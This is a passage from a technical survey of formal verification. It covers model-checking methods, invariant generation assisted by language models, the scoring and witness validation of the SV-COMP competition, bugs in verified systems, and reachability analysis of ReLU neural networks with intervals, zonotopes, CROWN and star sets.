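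McMillan tested interpolation on 20 true properties of a Sun processor. It proved 19 of them, while checking with binary decision diagrams proved none within 30 minutes each. Beyer, Lee and Wendler (2025) adapt the algorithm to software in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* and report that it is still state of the art for hardware. According to the University of Waterloo's *Unbounded Model Checking* slides, one weakness is that the basic version reuses no information from one bounded search to the next.

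### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction replaces a program's data with a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, such as "the lock is held" or "x > 0". The resulting program has only Boolean variables, so a verifier can search all its states even if the original has infinitely many. The difficulty is choosing the predicates. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, finds them in a loop:

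1. **Abstract:** build the Boolean program from the current predicates. Wherever they do not determine what happens next, allow every possibility.
2. **Search:** look for a bad state in the Boolean program. If there is none, answer "safe", because the Boolean program includes every run of the original.
3. **Replay:** if there is one, check whether the original program can follow the same trace. If it can, report a bug.
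4. **Refine:** if it cannot, find out why, add a predicate that rules out the trace, and go back to 1.

*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes how Microsoft's SLAM project automated this loop for C programs. SLAM was used mainly to check Windows device drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware. A driver must, for example, strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. In the article's example, the driver acquires the lock if x > 0, copies some data, and releases the lock if x > 0.

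The first abstraction has one predicate, "the lock is held", and does not track x. Each test can therefore be true or false independently of the other, and the search finds a trace that skips the acquisition but performs the release. The original program cannot follow this trace, because x > 0 would have to be false at the first test and true at the second, and x does not change in between. SLAM therefore adds the predicate "x > 0". Both tests now have the same outcome, and the second search proves the driver safe.

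Lecture slides from the University of Michigan give the example of a loop that acquires a lock and sets old := new. If there is a request to handle, the loop releases the lock and adds 1 to new. It repeats as long as new ≠ old, and the program then releases the lock. With only the predicate "the lock is held", the search finds a trace that handles no request, repeats the loop and acquires the lock twice. The program cannot follow this trace, because new still equals old and the loop would have ended. Adding the predicate "new = old", which records whether the variables are equal but not their values, lets the search establish that the program holds the lock at the end of each round exactly when new = old, which proves the rule.

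The refinement loop may never end. For the integer counter without wraparound, refinement could keep adding predicates such as "x = 5", "x = 3", "x = 1" and "x = −1" without ever adding "x is even". SLAM nevertheless reached a definite result in over 96% of checks on large classes of drivers. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran SLAM on 140 drivers after all its other tools, and SLAM found another 270 real bugs. Between 90% and 98% of its bug reports were correct, depending on the type of driver. SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, or prove properties that depend on data structures such as linked lists. It worked well on drivers because most of their rules are about the order of calls and need few predicates.

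### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, fixes in advance what kind of facts the analysis can use. This choice is called the abstract domain. With intervals, for example, the analysis records only a lowest and a highest value for each variable. It then runs the program on intervals instead of numbers. Consider this loop:

x := 0; while x < 1000: x := x + 2

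At the top of the loop, x first lies in [0, 0]. After one round it lies in [2, 2], and the smallest interval that contains both is [0, 2]. Further rounds give [0, 4], [0, 6] and so on. The interval would take about 500 rounds to stop growing, and would never stop if the loop had no limit. Widening avoids this by assuming that the upper bound will keep rising and replacing it with infinity, which gives [0, ∞).

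The analysis then checks this guess. Inside the loop x is below 1000, so it lies in [0, 999], and adding 2 gives [2, 1001]. This lies within [0, ∞), so no step leaves that interval, and the guess is an inductive invariant. A further pass, called narrowing, combines the starting value with [2, 1001] and tightens the interval to [0, 1001]. When the loop ends, x is at least 1000, so it is 1000 or 1001.

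This proves that x never exceeds 1001. But if the program then asserts that x = 1000, the analysis reports a possible error at x = 1001. This is a false alarm, because x is always even and an interval cannot express that. The counter that wraps around at 8 also causes a false alarm, because its interval grows to [0, 7], which includes the bad state. An analysis that also records whether each variable is even or odd proves both claims.

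With widening, the analysis always finishes, and its "safe" answers are correct. But an alarm does not include an execution trace, so the user has to work out whether it is real or add a more precise domain.

### Choosing a method

These methods fail in different ways, so it often makes sense to run several on the same problem. Some starting points are:

| Situation | Method to try first | Reason |
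|---|---|---|
| The system probably has a bug | Bounded model checking | It finds traces quickly |
| The property is close to inductive | k-induction | It is a small addition to bounded model checking |
| A circuit or other finite system with many bits | IC3 or interpolation | Neither has to compute the exact reachable set |
| A rule about the order of calls in a program | Predicate abstraction | A few predicates are often enough |
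| A large program and a common error, such as overflow | Abstract interpretation | It always finishes, but may give false alarms |

An invariant found by one method can also help another. If abstract interpretation shows that x is even, k-induction can assume this and prove "x ≠ 7" with k = 1.

### Invariants proposed by language models

Checking an invariant is usually much easier than finding one. A language model can therefore propose candidates from the program's text, and a verifier can check them. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the C verifier of that name, describes using this method with k-induction. The verifier adds the valid loop invariants to its assumptions and returns the others to the language model for correction.

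*Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports that this method solves 100% of Code2Inv, an older benchmark of short loops, mainly because it used reasoning models. For hardware, *Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) reports correct inductive arguments for 90% of its problems, counting a problem as solved if any of the prompting methods succeeded. Neither result shows whether language models do better than the best conventional tools.

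*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could help a verifier on 866 C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. The system asks the model for one invariant per program and passes it to UAutomizer, a leading verifier that can also find invariants without AI. With a limit of 60 seconds, GPT-5.2 helped solve 21 programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone. With a limit of 500 seconds, that number fell to one. Taking the best of eight proposals raised these numbers to 25 and 3. On this benchmark, the language model mostly sped up proofs that UAutomizer would have found anyway. The system did better on a separate set of hard programs, solving 24 that UAutomizer had failed to solve in ten minutes.

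Wei and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Only 7 of the proposed invariants were false. Another 19 repeated the assertion that the verifier was trying to prove, and 9 were trivial, such as a simple bound on a variable. A useful invariant has to be true and strong enough to help prove the assertion. In their example, the program asserts that x ≠ 700. The invariant "x > 0" is true but does not rule out 700, while "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 is divisible by 7.

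A good proposed invariant can also replace a very long one. In an example from *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026), UAutomizer's invariant for an integer division program listed 18 separate cases for different powers of two. A small language model trained on selected invariants generated a × y = b, which covers all 18 cases. The shorter invariant reduced the verification time from 214 seconds to 5.4.

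The gains are larger for loops that behave differently in different phases. *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) presents CLOVER, a system that prompts GPT-5.1 for a separate condition for each branch of the loop. If the combined invariant fails, the solver returns a state that breaks it, and CLOVER prompts the model to correct only the branch responsible. In one of the paper's programs, y follows a different formula in each of four ranges of x. The model got the ranges right but some of the formulas wrong. For x between 5,000 and 6,000, for example, it first proposed y = 25,000 − 3x and later corrected this to y = 28,000 − 4x.

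CLOVER solved 35 of 54 multiphase loops, while the best non-AI tool, ImplCheck, solved 22. When CLOVER had to regenerate the whole invariant after each failure, it solved only 27. Of 366 simpler programs, CLOVER solved 355 and UAutomizer solved 321. This comparison is somewhat unfair to UAutomizer, which can prove a program safe without producing an invariant in the form that Wang and colleagues counted. CLOVER was much slower than ImplCheck on the multiphase loops, averaging 167 seconds compared with 9.

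Many of the loops that CLOVER could not solve use remainders. In one of them, x counts from 0 to 999 and starts again at 0, y goes up by 1 at every step, and z goes up by 2 while x is below 500. The claim is that y = z whenever x returns to 0. None of the tools found an invariant, although a short one exists: z = y + x in the first half of each cycle, and z = y + 1000 − x in the second.

Jiang (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving*, tested a system called HornCraft on problems written as constrained Horn clauses, a logical format into which many verifiers translate programs. The test set was 260 competition problems that Spacer, a solver based on IC3, had failed to solve in 30 minutes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, HornCraft solved 228 of them, finding 186 safe and 42 unsafe. It solved 103 of the 118 problems in the set that another solver, Golem, had left unsolved in the competition. Because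 Jiang chose problems that Spacer had failed to solve, the result shows that language models can extend what existing solvers do, but not that HornCraft is better overall. Jiang also ran each configuration only once, and the language model's answers can vary between runs.

Besides invariants, HornCraft's language model proposes shortcuts for finding bugs. One of Jiang's examples is a loop much like the one with remainders above, but with a bug that takes 1,000 steps to appear. The model proposes one formula for the combined effect of the first 500 steps and another for the next 500. The solver checks these by building them up from shortcuts that cover fewer steps, such as two or four, and then needs only two jumps to reach the bug. Without shortcuts, HornCraft found 22 of the unsafe problems instead of 42.

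### Why a wrong proposal does not lead to a wrong verdict

Suppose a language model proposes "x is a multiple of 4" for the counter that wraps round at 8. The solver rejects this because the counter goes from 0 to 2, which is not a multiple of 4. If the model proposes "x is less than 8" instead, the solver confirms it, but the proof is incomplete because this does not exclude the bad state 7. Either failure takes some time, and the verifier can then request another proposal. It reports "safe" only when a proposal passes every check.

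The order of these checks does not matter, as long as all of them succeed. Wei and colleagues' system runs two of them at the same time, checking whether the proposed invariant is true and whether the assertion holds if we assume the invariant. If the proposal is "x is always 0", then x can never be 7 under that assumption, but it might still reach 7 in the real program. The system therefore accepts a proof from the second check only if the first also succeeds. A bug found in the second check is real even if the proposal is false, because an assumption can only remove runs.

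This guarantee holds only if the verifier is sound and the language model cannot change what is being verified. Wei and colleagues insert the proposed condition into the program's code, where an expression such as "x = 3" would assign 3 to x instead of comparing them. The verifier would then check a different program, so their system rejects any proposal that contains an assignment.

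## How well software verifiers do, and how their answers are checked

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. The largest public test of their answers is SV-COMP, the annual competition that supplied many of the test programs in the previous section. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes its fifteenth edition, which compared 74 verifiers.

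### The tasks

Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer, which the organisers use for scoring. There were 36,402 tasks with C programs and 1,731 with Java programs. The C tasks covered six properties:

- The program never calls a given function.
- It accesses and frees only valid memory, and never loses track of memory it has allocated.
- It frees all its memory before it ends.
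- Its signed integers never overflow.
- It has no data races.
- It always terminates.

The first is a plain reachability question. It can express any assertion, because the program can call an error function in the branch where the assertion fails. Termination is a liveness property, and the other five are safety properties. A verifier had 15 minutes of CPU time and 15 GB of memory for each task.

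### How the scoring treats wrong answers

| Answer | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | +2 | −32 |
| "Unsafe" | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

Where the rules require evidence, a correct answer earns points only if a second tool confirms the evidence.

One wrong proof cancels out 16 correct ones, and one false alarm cancels out 16 correctly reported bugs. If a verifier's "safe" answer is right with probability p, it scores 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for "unsafe" is the same. The rules therefore favor answering "unknown" when the probability of being right is below this threshold, but they do not require a verifier to be sound. A tool that answers "safe" without a proof and is right 99% of the time still gains an average of 1.66 points per answer.

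The penalties also have little effect when nearly all the tasks have the same answer. The results page of SV-COMP (2026) lists 668 tasks about overflows in concurrent programs, of which 660 are safe and 8 are not. A program that always answered "safe" without reading its input would score 2 × 660 − 32 × 8 = 1,064 points out of a possible 1,328. Only two of the verifiers did better. But the same program would score about −13,900 over all the concurrency tasks, because many more of the other tasks contain bugs.

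### Results for the leading verifiers

C.ReachSafety is the category for the first property in sequential programs. It had 14,375 tasks and a maximum score of 23,331. C.Concurrency had 3,124 tasks about data races, overflows, memory safety and calls to an error function, with a maximum of 5,656. The top three in each were:

| Category | Verifier | Score (share of maximum) | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
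|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.ReachSafety | CPAchecker | 12,866 (55%) | 8,053 (56%) | 2 | 0 |
| C.ReachSafety | ESBMC-kind | 11,037 (47%) | 7,273 (51%) | 0 | 0 |
| C.ReachSafety | Symbiotic | 10,788 (46%) | 4,080 (28%) | 1 | 0 |
| C.Concurrency | Deagle | 4,630 (82%) | 2,513 (80%) | 1 | 3 |
| C.Concurrency | Dartagnan | 3,516 (62%) | 2,052 (66%) | 3 | 1 |
| C.Concurrency | iekke | 3,428 (61%) | 2,473 (79%) | 44 | 22 |

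Symbiotic solved far fewer tasks than ESBMC-kind but got almost the same score, because the competition divides each subcategory's score by its number of tasks before combining the scores. All 14 subcategories of C.ReachSafety therefore count equally. One of them contains 6,789 tasks, almost half the total, and ESBMC-kind earned 8,718 points in it while Symbiotic earned 2,260. Symbiotic made up most of the difference in smaller subcategories.

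Including answers that no second tool confirmed, the three leading verifiers in C.ReachSafety gave about 22,400 definite answers, and three of those answers were wrong. In C.Concurrency, 74 of about 7,400 were wrong, 66 of them from iekke. Iekke solved 421 more tasks than Dartagnan but ranked below it because of the penalties for wrong answers.

The ranking also leaves out verifiers that no longer have an active team. One of these, VeriAbsL, scored 14,404 in C.ReachSafety, more than the official winner.

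### A score of −12,677

CSeq, a verifier based on sequentialisation, scored −12,677 in C.Concurrency. SV-COMP confirms this total and lists scores by property: −4,222 for data races, −4,144 for overflows, −4,188 for memory safety and −112 for calls to an error function.

The results page gives no cause, but the overflow score implies that CSeq's mistakes there were mostly false alarms. Only 8 of the overflow tasks contain a bug, so CSeq can have lost at most 8 × 32 = 256 points for wrong proofs. It must have lost the other 3,888 or more points to false alarms, at 16 points each, so it reported at least 243 overflows that do not exist. The same calculation gives at least 196 false alarms about memory safety. For data races, the total does not show which kind of error was more common.

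Lazy-CSeq, a related tool without an active team, lost slightly more points than CSeq on overflows and memory safety but scored +400 on checking for calls to an error function. So the fault may be in how these tools handle or report particular properties, rather than in how they search the interleavings.

### Witnesses

A user who does not trust a verifier can ask it for a witness and check the witness with another tool, called a validator. A violation witness describes a path to the error. For the absolute-value function in the section on concurrency bugs, the witness could record the input −2,147,483,648. The validator follows the program along this path and confirms the witness if the overflow occurs.

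A correctness witness contains invariants. For the counter that goes up by 2 and wraps round at 8, one invariant could be that x is always even. The validator checks that this is true and uses it to prove that x is never 7. If the witness only includes the invariant that x is below 8, the validator has to find the rest of the proof itself. To encourage more useful witnesses, the organisers cut the time limit for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5. The limit for a violation witness was 1.5 minutes.

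Some correct answers received no points because no validator confirmed them in time or at all. This happened to 2,456 of ESBMC-kind's answers in C.ReachSafety, a quarter of its correct ones.

Every C property had a supported format for violation witnesses, but most had none for correctness witnesses that counted towards the score:

| Property | Programs | Correctness witness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
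| Function never called | Sequential, in most subcategories | Required |
| Function never called | Sequential, in the array, floating-point and heap subcategories | Not supported |
| No overflow | Sequential | Required |
| Function never called, no overflow | Concurrent | Trial only, with no effect on the score |
| Termination | All | Trial only, with no effect on the score |
| Memory safety, memory cleanup, no data races | All | Not supported |

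For Java, witnesses for valid assertions were also on trial, and there were none for the absence of runtime exceptions.

Throughout C.Concurrency, a verifier earned points for a "safe" answer that matched the expected one, whether or not it had a valid proof. RacerF, a data-race detector that relies mostly on heuristics and gives no formal guarantee, scored 1,398 out of 1,759 on the data-race tasks. That was only 28 points behind Goblint, the top-ranked verifier for that property.

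Validators also make mistakes. In C.ReachSafety, MetaVal, the best validator of correctness witnesses, confirmed 17 that were wrong. In the same category, CPAchecker refuted 131 correct violation witnesses and UAutomizer refuted 158. These counts are uncertain because Beyer and Strejček usually had no independent answer for whether a witness was correct, so they relied on a vote that required at least two validators and 75% agreement. Some tools, including CPAchecker and UAutomizer, compete as both verifiers and validators, so a validator may share much of its code with the verifier it checks.

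A wrong verdict earns no points in the competition even if it is confirmed, because the organisers also compare the verdict with the expected answer. Users who verify their own code have no expected answer to compare with.

### Why the scores do not carry over to other code

The teams know most of the tasks in advance. During a training phase, the organisers run each verifier on the tasks and return the results to its team, which can then fix the tool and resubmit it. The organisers freeze the tasks only about two weeks before this phase ends. The scores therefore measure how well a tool does on programs its developers have had a chance to prepare for.

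Results also vary widely between kinds of program. The 2026 tasks included 836 based on the TDX Module, security-critical firmware from Intel. The best verifier scored 71 out of a possible 1,014 points on them. Huawei sponsored a separate ranking on 66 tasks selected from C.Concurrency, with a maximum score of 123. Deagle, which won the full category, scored −11 on these tasks, while Dartagnan scored 71.

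Holter, Saan and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Static Data Race Verification for C*, tested the 2023 competition versions of seven verifiers on 18 real programs. In that competition, 678 of the 705 race-free programs had been proved race-free by at least one tool. Those programs averaged 180 lines, compared with 6,664 for the real ones. Although the verifiers now had two hours of CPU time per program, five of the seven reached no verdict on any real program. The other two proved only two programs race-free between them. A testing tool that runs the code found races in seven of the 18, but none of the verifiers reported a specific race.

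Many of these failures had mundane causes. One verifier could not parse the standard header files, and others did not support common library functions such as memset, which fills a block of memory with one value. But some programs also used threads in ways the verifiers could not analyse. For example, each thread may work on its own part of a shared array, so that no two threads touch the same element. Holter and colleagues turned 20 such patterns into small test programs, and together the tools gave sound proofs for only 8 of them.

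They also tested the tools on versions of many of the patterns with a race added. Goblint, which had no wrong answers in the 2023 competition, reported two of these faulty versions as race-free, and Deagle reported six. The group, which includes developers of Goblint, has since added its test programs to the competition's collection, so newer versions of the tools may do better on them.

### What a correct "safe" leaves out

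Even when a verifier's answer is correct, it may have checked the wrong property. A proof that a program never calls its error function does not rule out an overflow, and a proof that code matches a specification is of limited use if the specification is wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reports an error in a specification in libcrux, a cryptographic library with machine-checked proofs. The formal specification of one decompression step used the wrong rounding constant, so a proof based on it cannot show that the code decompresses data correctly.

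The model of the environment may also leave out faults that can occur, like the earlier model of the alternating bit protocol in which the line never loses a message. Harnesses that restrict a function's inputs can hide bugs in the same way.

The compiler and hardware may also behave differently from the model. Beyer and Strejček point out that C has no clear formal semantics, so a verifier's developers have to interpret the language themselves. C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. A verifier that considers only one order can miss a bug that appears under another.

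Proving that a concurrent program has no data races removes much of the uncertainty about how memory will behave. Holter and colleagues explain that if no interleaving of the program's steps contains a race, the program will behave like one of those interleavings even on processors with store buffers. This does not help with the plain form of Peterson's algorithm, which has data races because its processes read and write the same ordinary variables without any other synchronisation.

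The program that checks a proof can also have a bug. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and its kernel accepts or rejects each step. In July 2026 someone published a forged Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, is false. Openwall (2026) reports that the kernel accepted the proof, and advises rechecking affected proofs with a corrected version.

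### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by testing the systems and reading their code. Many of the bugs were serious, and some could crash servers.

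Defenders of verification can reply that such bugs lie at the boundary of the proof. For example, a distributed system needs an operating system to send its messages, and the proof assumes without proving that the operating system works in a certain way. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, describes bugs where verified and unverified parts meet, and adds that the specifications are unverified and may be too weak or too strong.

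A more recent case supports this reply. A 2026 post on kirancodes.me describes 105 million test runs of lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean. The runs turned up no memory errors in the program's own code, but they revealed two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. It took a size from the file and tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size, so a malicious file could make the program fail. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on.

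But the reply does not cover every bug, and users run the unverified parts of the system too. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi argues that users get false assurance when developers do not make clear which parts of a library the proofs cover. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which was in a public dispute with the libraries' developers.

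## Computing the outputs a neural network can produce

A feedforward neural network is a program without loops that passes a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each hidden layer first computes an affine map, z = Wx + b, using a weight matrix W and a bias vector b that were set by training. It then applies an activation function to each entry of z separately. In a ReLU network this function is h = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron is one entry of z together with its ReLU. The last layer is usually just an affine map.

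*An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) takes the reachability question from software, with mutual exclusion as its example, and restates it for neural networks. Let f be the function the network computes, X a set of inputs, U a set of unsafe outputs, and f(X) the set of all outputs that inputs in X can produce. The network is safe for inputs in X exactly when f(X) and U have no element in common.

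In one example, Lomuscio and Maganti analysed a network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The network gives each push a score. X contains the situations in which the cart is near the centre and almost still while the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees to the right. An output is safe only if the score for pushing right is at least 100 higher than the score for pushing left. They proved that no input in X produces an unsafe output.

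Much of the method carries over from programs. We can start with X and compute the set of outputs one layer at a time, just as forward search applies Post. If the exact set becomes too complicated, we can over-approximate it with a simpler shape, as abstract interpretation does for program statements. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the shape computed for each layer must contain every true output of that layer.

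The states, however, are lists of real numbers, and even a tiny range of inputs contains infinitely many, so a search cannot visit them one by one. But the analysis always ends after the last layer, so it needs no fixed point, widening or inductive invariant unless the network's outputs feed back into its inputs, as in a control loop. Each input also has only one possible run. The reachable set is hard to compute because each ReLU can add another fold to its shape.

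### A network with two neurons

The following network is small enough to analyse by hand with every method in this section. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1].

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = max(0, z₁)
z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y = 0. The exact range of y is therefore [0, 2].

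The simplest over-approximation uses intervals. Both z₁ and z₂ lie in [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2], and their sum, y, lies in [0, 4]. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The upper bound is twice the true maximum because intervals do not record how h₁ and h₂ depend on each other. h₁ is 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ is 2 only when x₂ is −1, so they cannot both be 2 at once. Such errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer.

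### Why only some neurons cause a loss

Suppose we know that a neuron's z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU gives h = z. If u ≤ 0, it gives h = 0. In both cases h is a linear function of z, so a method that tracks linear relationships loses no precision.

Only neurons with l < 0 < u, which many papers call unstable, are difficult to handle. The bounds leave the neuron's sign undecided, and the graph of h has a corner at 0, so no single line describes it over this range. An exact method has to split the set into two cases, and an approximate method has to enclose the bent graph in a simpler shape.

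The best straight upper bound passes through the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, which gives

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The linear upper bound is as low as possible everywhere between l and u, because any line above the graph must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. The lower bound can be h ≥ az for any slope a from 0 to 1. In the example, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper bound is h ≤ (z + 2)/2.

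With a smaller input set, the same network causes no loss of precision. If x₁ lies in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], neither z₁ nor z₂ can be negative, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. Then y = 2x₁, and its range is exactly [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic still gives [0, 3] because it ignores the relationship between z₁ and z₂.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope stores these relationships. It is a set of the form

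{ c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₖgₖ : each εᵢ lies in [−1, 1] }

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are the generators. Two coordinates that use the same εᵢ depend on each other. An affine map causes no error: we multiply the centre and every generator by W and add b to the centre.

In the example, ε₁ is x₁ and ε₂ is x₂, so z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂. For each undecided ReLU, the standard method encloses the graph between two parallel lines. Both have the slope λ = u/(u − l). The upper one is the line derived above, and the lower one is λz. A new variable, with a coefficient equal to half the vertical distance between the lines, covers the band between them. With λ = 1/2, this gives

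h₁ = (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₃/2
h₂ = (ε₁ − ε₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₄/2
y = 1 + ε₁ + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2

The range of y is therefore [−1, 3]. The upper bound is better than with intervals because ε₂ cancels. The lower bound is worse, as it allows negative values, which a sum of two ReLUs cannot take. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the parallelogram between the two lines has a smaller area than the interval's box but includes negative values, so neither shape contains the other. Since both ranges are correct, y must lie in their intersection, [0, 3]. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes an improved ReLU step for cases where interval bounds are also available.

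Zonotopes are fast to compute with. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, each undecided neuron adds one generator and other neurons add none. The range of a coordinate is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its generators, so no solver is needed. AI², which Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early system that used zonotopes. According to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), it could automatically prove safety and robustness properties of convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

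An ordinary zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre, while the true set of outputs may be neither. Two extensions allow other shapes. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the variables, so they can describe curves such as the points (ε, ε²). Hybrid zonotopes add variables that can only be −1 or 1, along with linear equations that the variables must satisfy. For example, if β is one of these added variables, 2β + ε describes two separate intervals, [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives the formal definition of hybrid zonotopes.

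The graph of an undecided ReLU consists of two line segments, so one two-valued variable is enough to represent it exactly. The example needs two of these variables, and the result is the exact range [0, 2]. *pyspect* (2025) describes a hybrid zonotope as a union of constrained zonotopes, one for each combination of the two-valued variables. The description stays short even if this union is enormous, but finding the largest output may mean examining very many combinations.

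### Linear bounds by backward substitution

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, looks for two linear functions of the inputs, one below the output and one above it. It starts from the output and works backward. In the example, we take y = h₁ + h₂, replace each h with its upper line and then replace each z with its definition:

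y ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

If both lower lines have slope 0, then y ≥ 0, and the range is [0, 3].

The sign of each coefficient determines which line to use. If the output were h₁ − h₂, its upper bound would need the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂. With a lower line of slope 0, this gives h₁ − h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum.

In a larger network, the method repeats this substitution at every layer. Suppose the row of numbers A holds the current coefficients of one layer's h values. To express the bound in terms of the layer before, the method replaces A with

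A × D × W

where W is the layer's weight matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the chosen lines. The constant terms accumulate separately. Once only the inputs remain, finding the extreme value is easy. If each input can differ from its central value by at most r, the lowest value is the one at the centre minus r times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

The lines depend on l and u, so the method first computes these bounds for every hidden neuron by treating the neuron as the output of a shorter network and substituting backward. For m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give a total running time proportional to m²n³. They report bounding a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. To save time, a tool can instead take l and u from intervals, as *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for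 Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes, but the bounds are looser.

CROWN chooses the lower slope a that leaves the smallest area between the line az and the ReLU. This area is (1 − a)u²/2 to the right of 0 and al²/2 to the left. The total changes linearly with a, so it is smallest at a = 1 if u is larger than |l| and at a = 0 if u is smaller. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on image classifiers by finding the largest change to an image for which each could prove that the predicted class still scores higher than another, randomly chosen class. On two large ReLU networks, CROWN's guarantees covered changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

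The smallest area does not always give the best bound on the output, though. In the example u = |l|, so every slope leaves the same area. CROWN's rule then sets a = 1, which gives y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, and this can be as low as −2. The lower bound rises to −1 with a = 1/2, which gives the same lower lines as the zonotope, and to 0 with a = 0.

### Optimised slopes

α-CROWN treats each lower slope as a number to optimise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, use gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains neural networks. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so the method can stop at any time without losing soundness.

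With slopes α₁ and α₂, the lower bound in the example is

y ≥ (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ ≥ −2 × max(α₁, α₂)

The optimisation starts with both slopes at 1, reduces them to 0, and raises the lower bound from −2 to 0. The upper bound stays at 3 because it does not depend on these slopes.

In deeper networks, a better slope can also remove errors in later layers. Suppose we add a neuron w = max(0, y) and make the new output v = w − y. Since y is never negative, v is always 0. But with slopes of 1 in the first layer, the analysis puts y in [−2, 3], so it treats the new neuron as undecided. The neuron's upper line is w ≤ 3(y + 2)/5, which gives v ≤ (6 − 2y)/5.

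We could use a linear program, which finds the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints. It can combine all the lower lines at once to get y ≥ 0, but it still uses the upper line for w that we calculated from −2 and 3, so it gives v ≤ 1.2. If we first optimise the slopes, y lies in [0, 3], the new neuron is no longer undecided, and v is exactly 0. Xu and colleagues say this is why α-CROWN can produce tighter bounds than a linear program. α-CROWN can also be 10 to 100 times faster, because it runs well on graphics processors.

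### Star sets

None of the linear bounds above brings the maximum of y below 3. Splitting the set wherever a ReLU is undecided does, and star sets make this relatively cheap. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define a star as

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }

A star has the same form as a zonotope, c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, but the variables α₁ to αₘ can satisfy any list of linear inequalities instead of each lying in [−1, 1]. A star can represent any bounded convex polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and no dents. An affine map changes only c and the vectors v, and cutting the set along a plane adds one inequality.

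At each undecided neuron, the exact method cuts the star in two. In the half where z ≥ 0 it leaves z unchanged, and in the other half it sets z to 0. The example has two undecided neurons, so it ends with four stars:

| Region | Output | Range |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ | [0, 2] |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ | [0, 2] |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | y = x₁ − x₂ | [0, 2] |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

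Together they give the exact range, [0, 2]. The stars also identify every input that causes a violation, whereas most other methods return a single counterexample. If outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe, the violating inputs are those with x₁ ≥ 0.75 in the first region, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 in the second and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.5 in the third.

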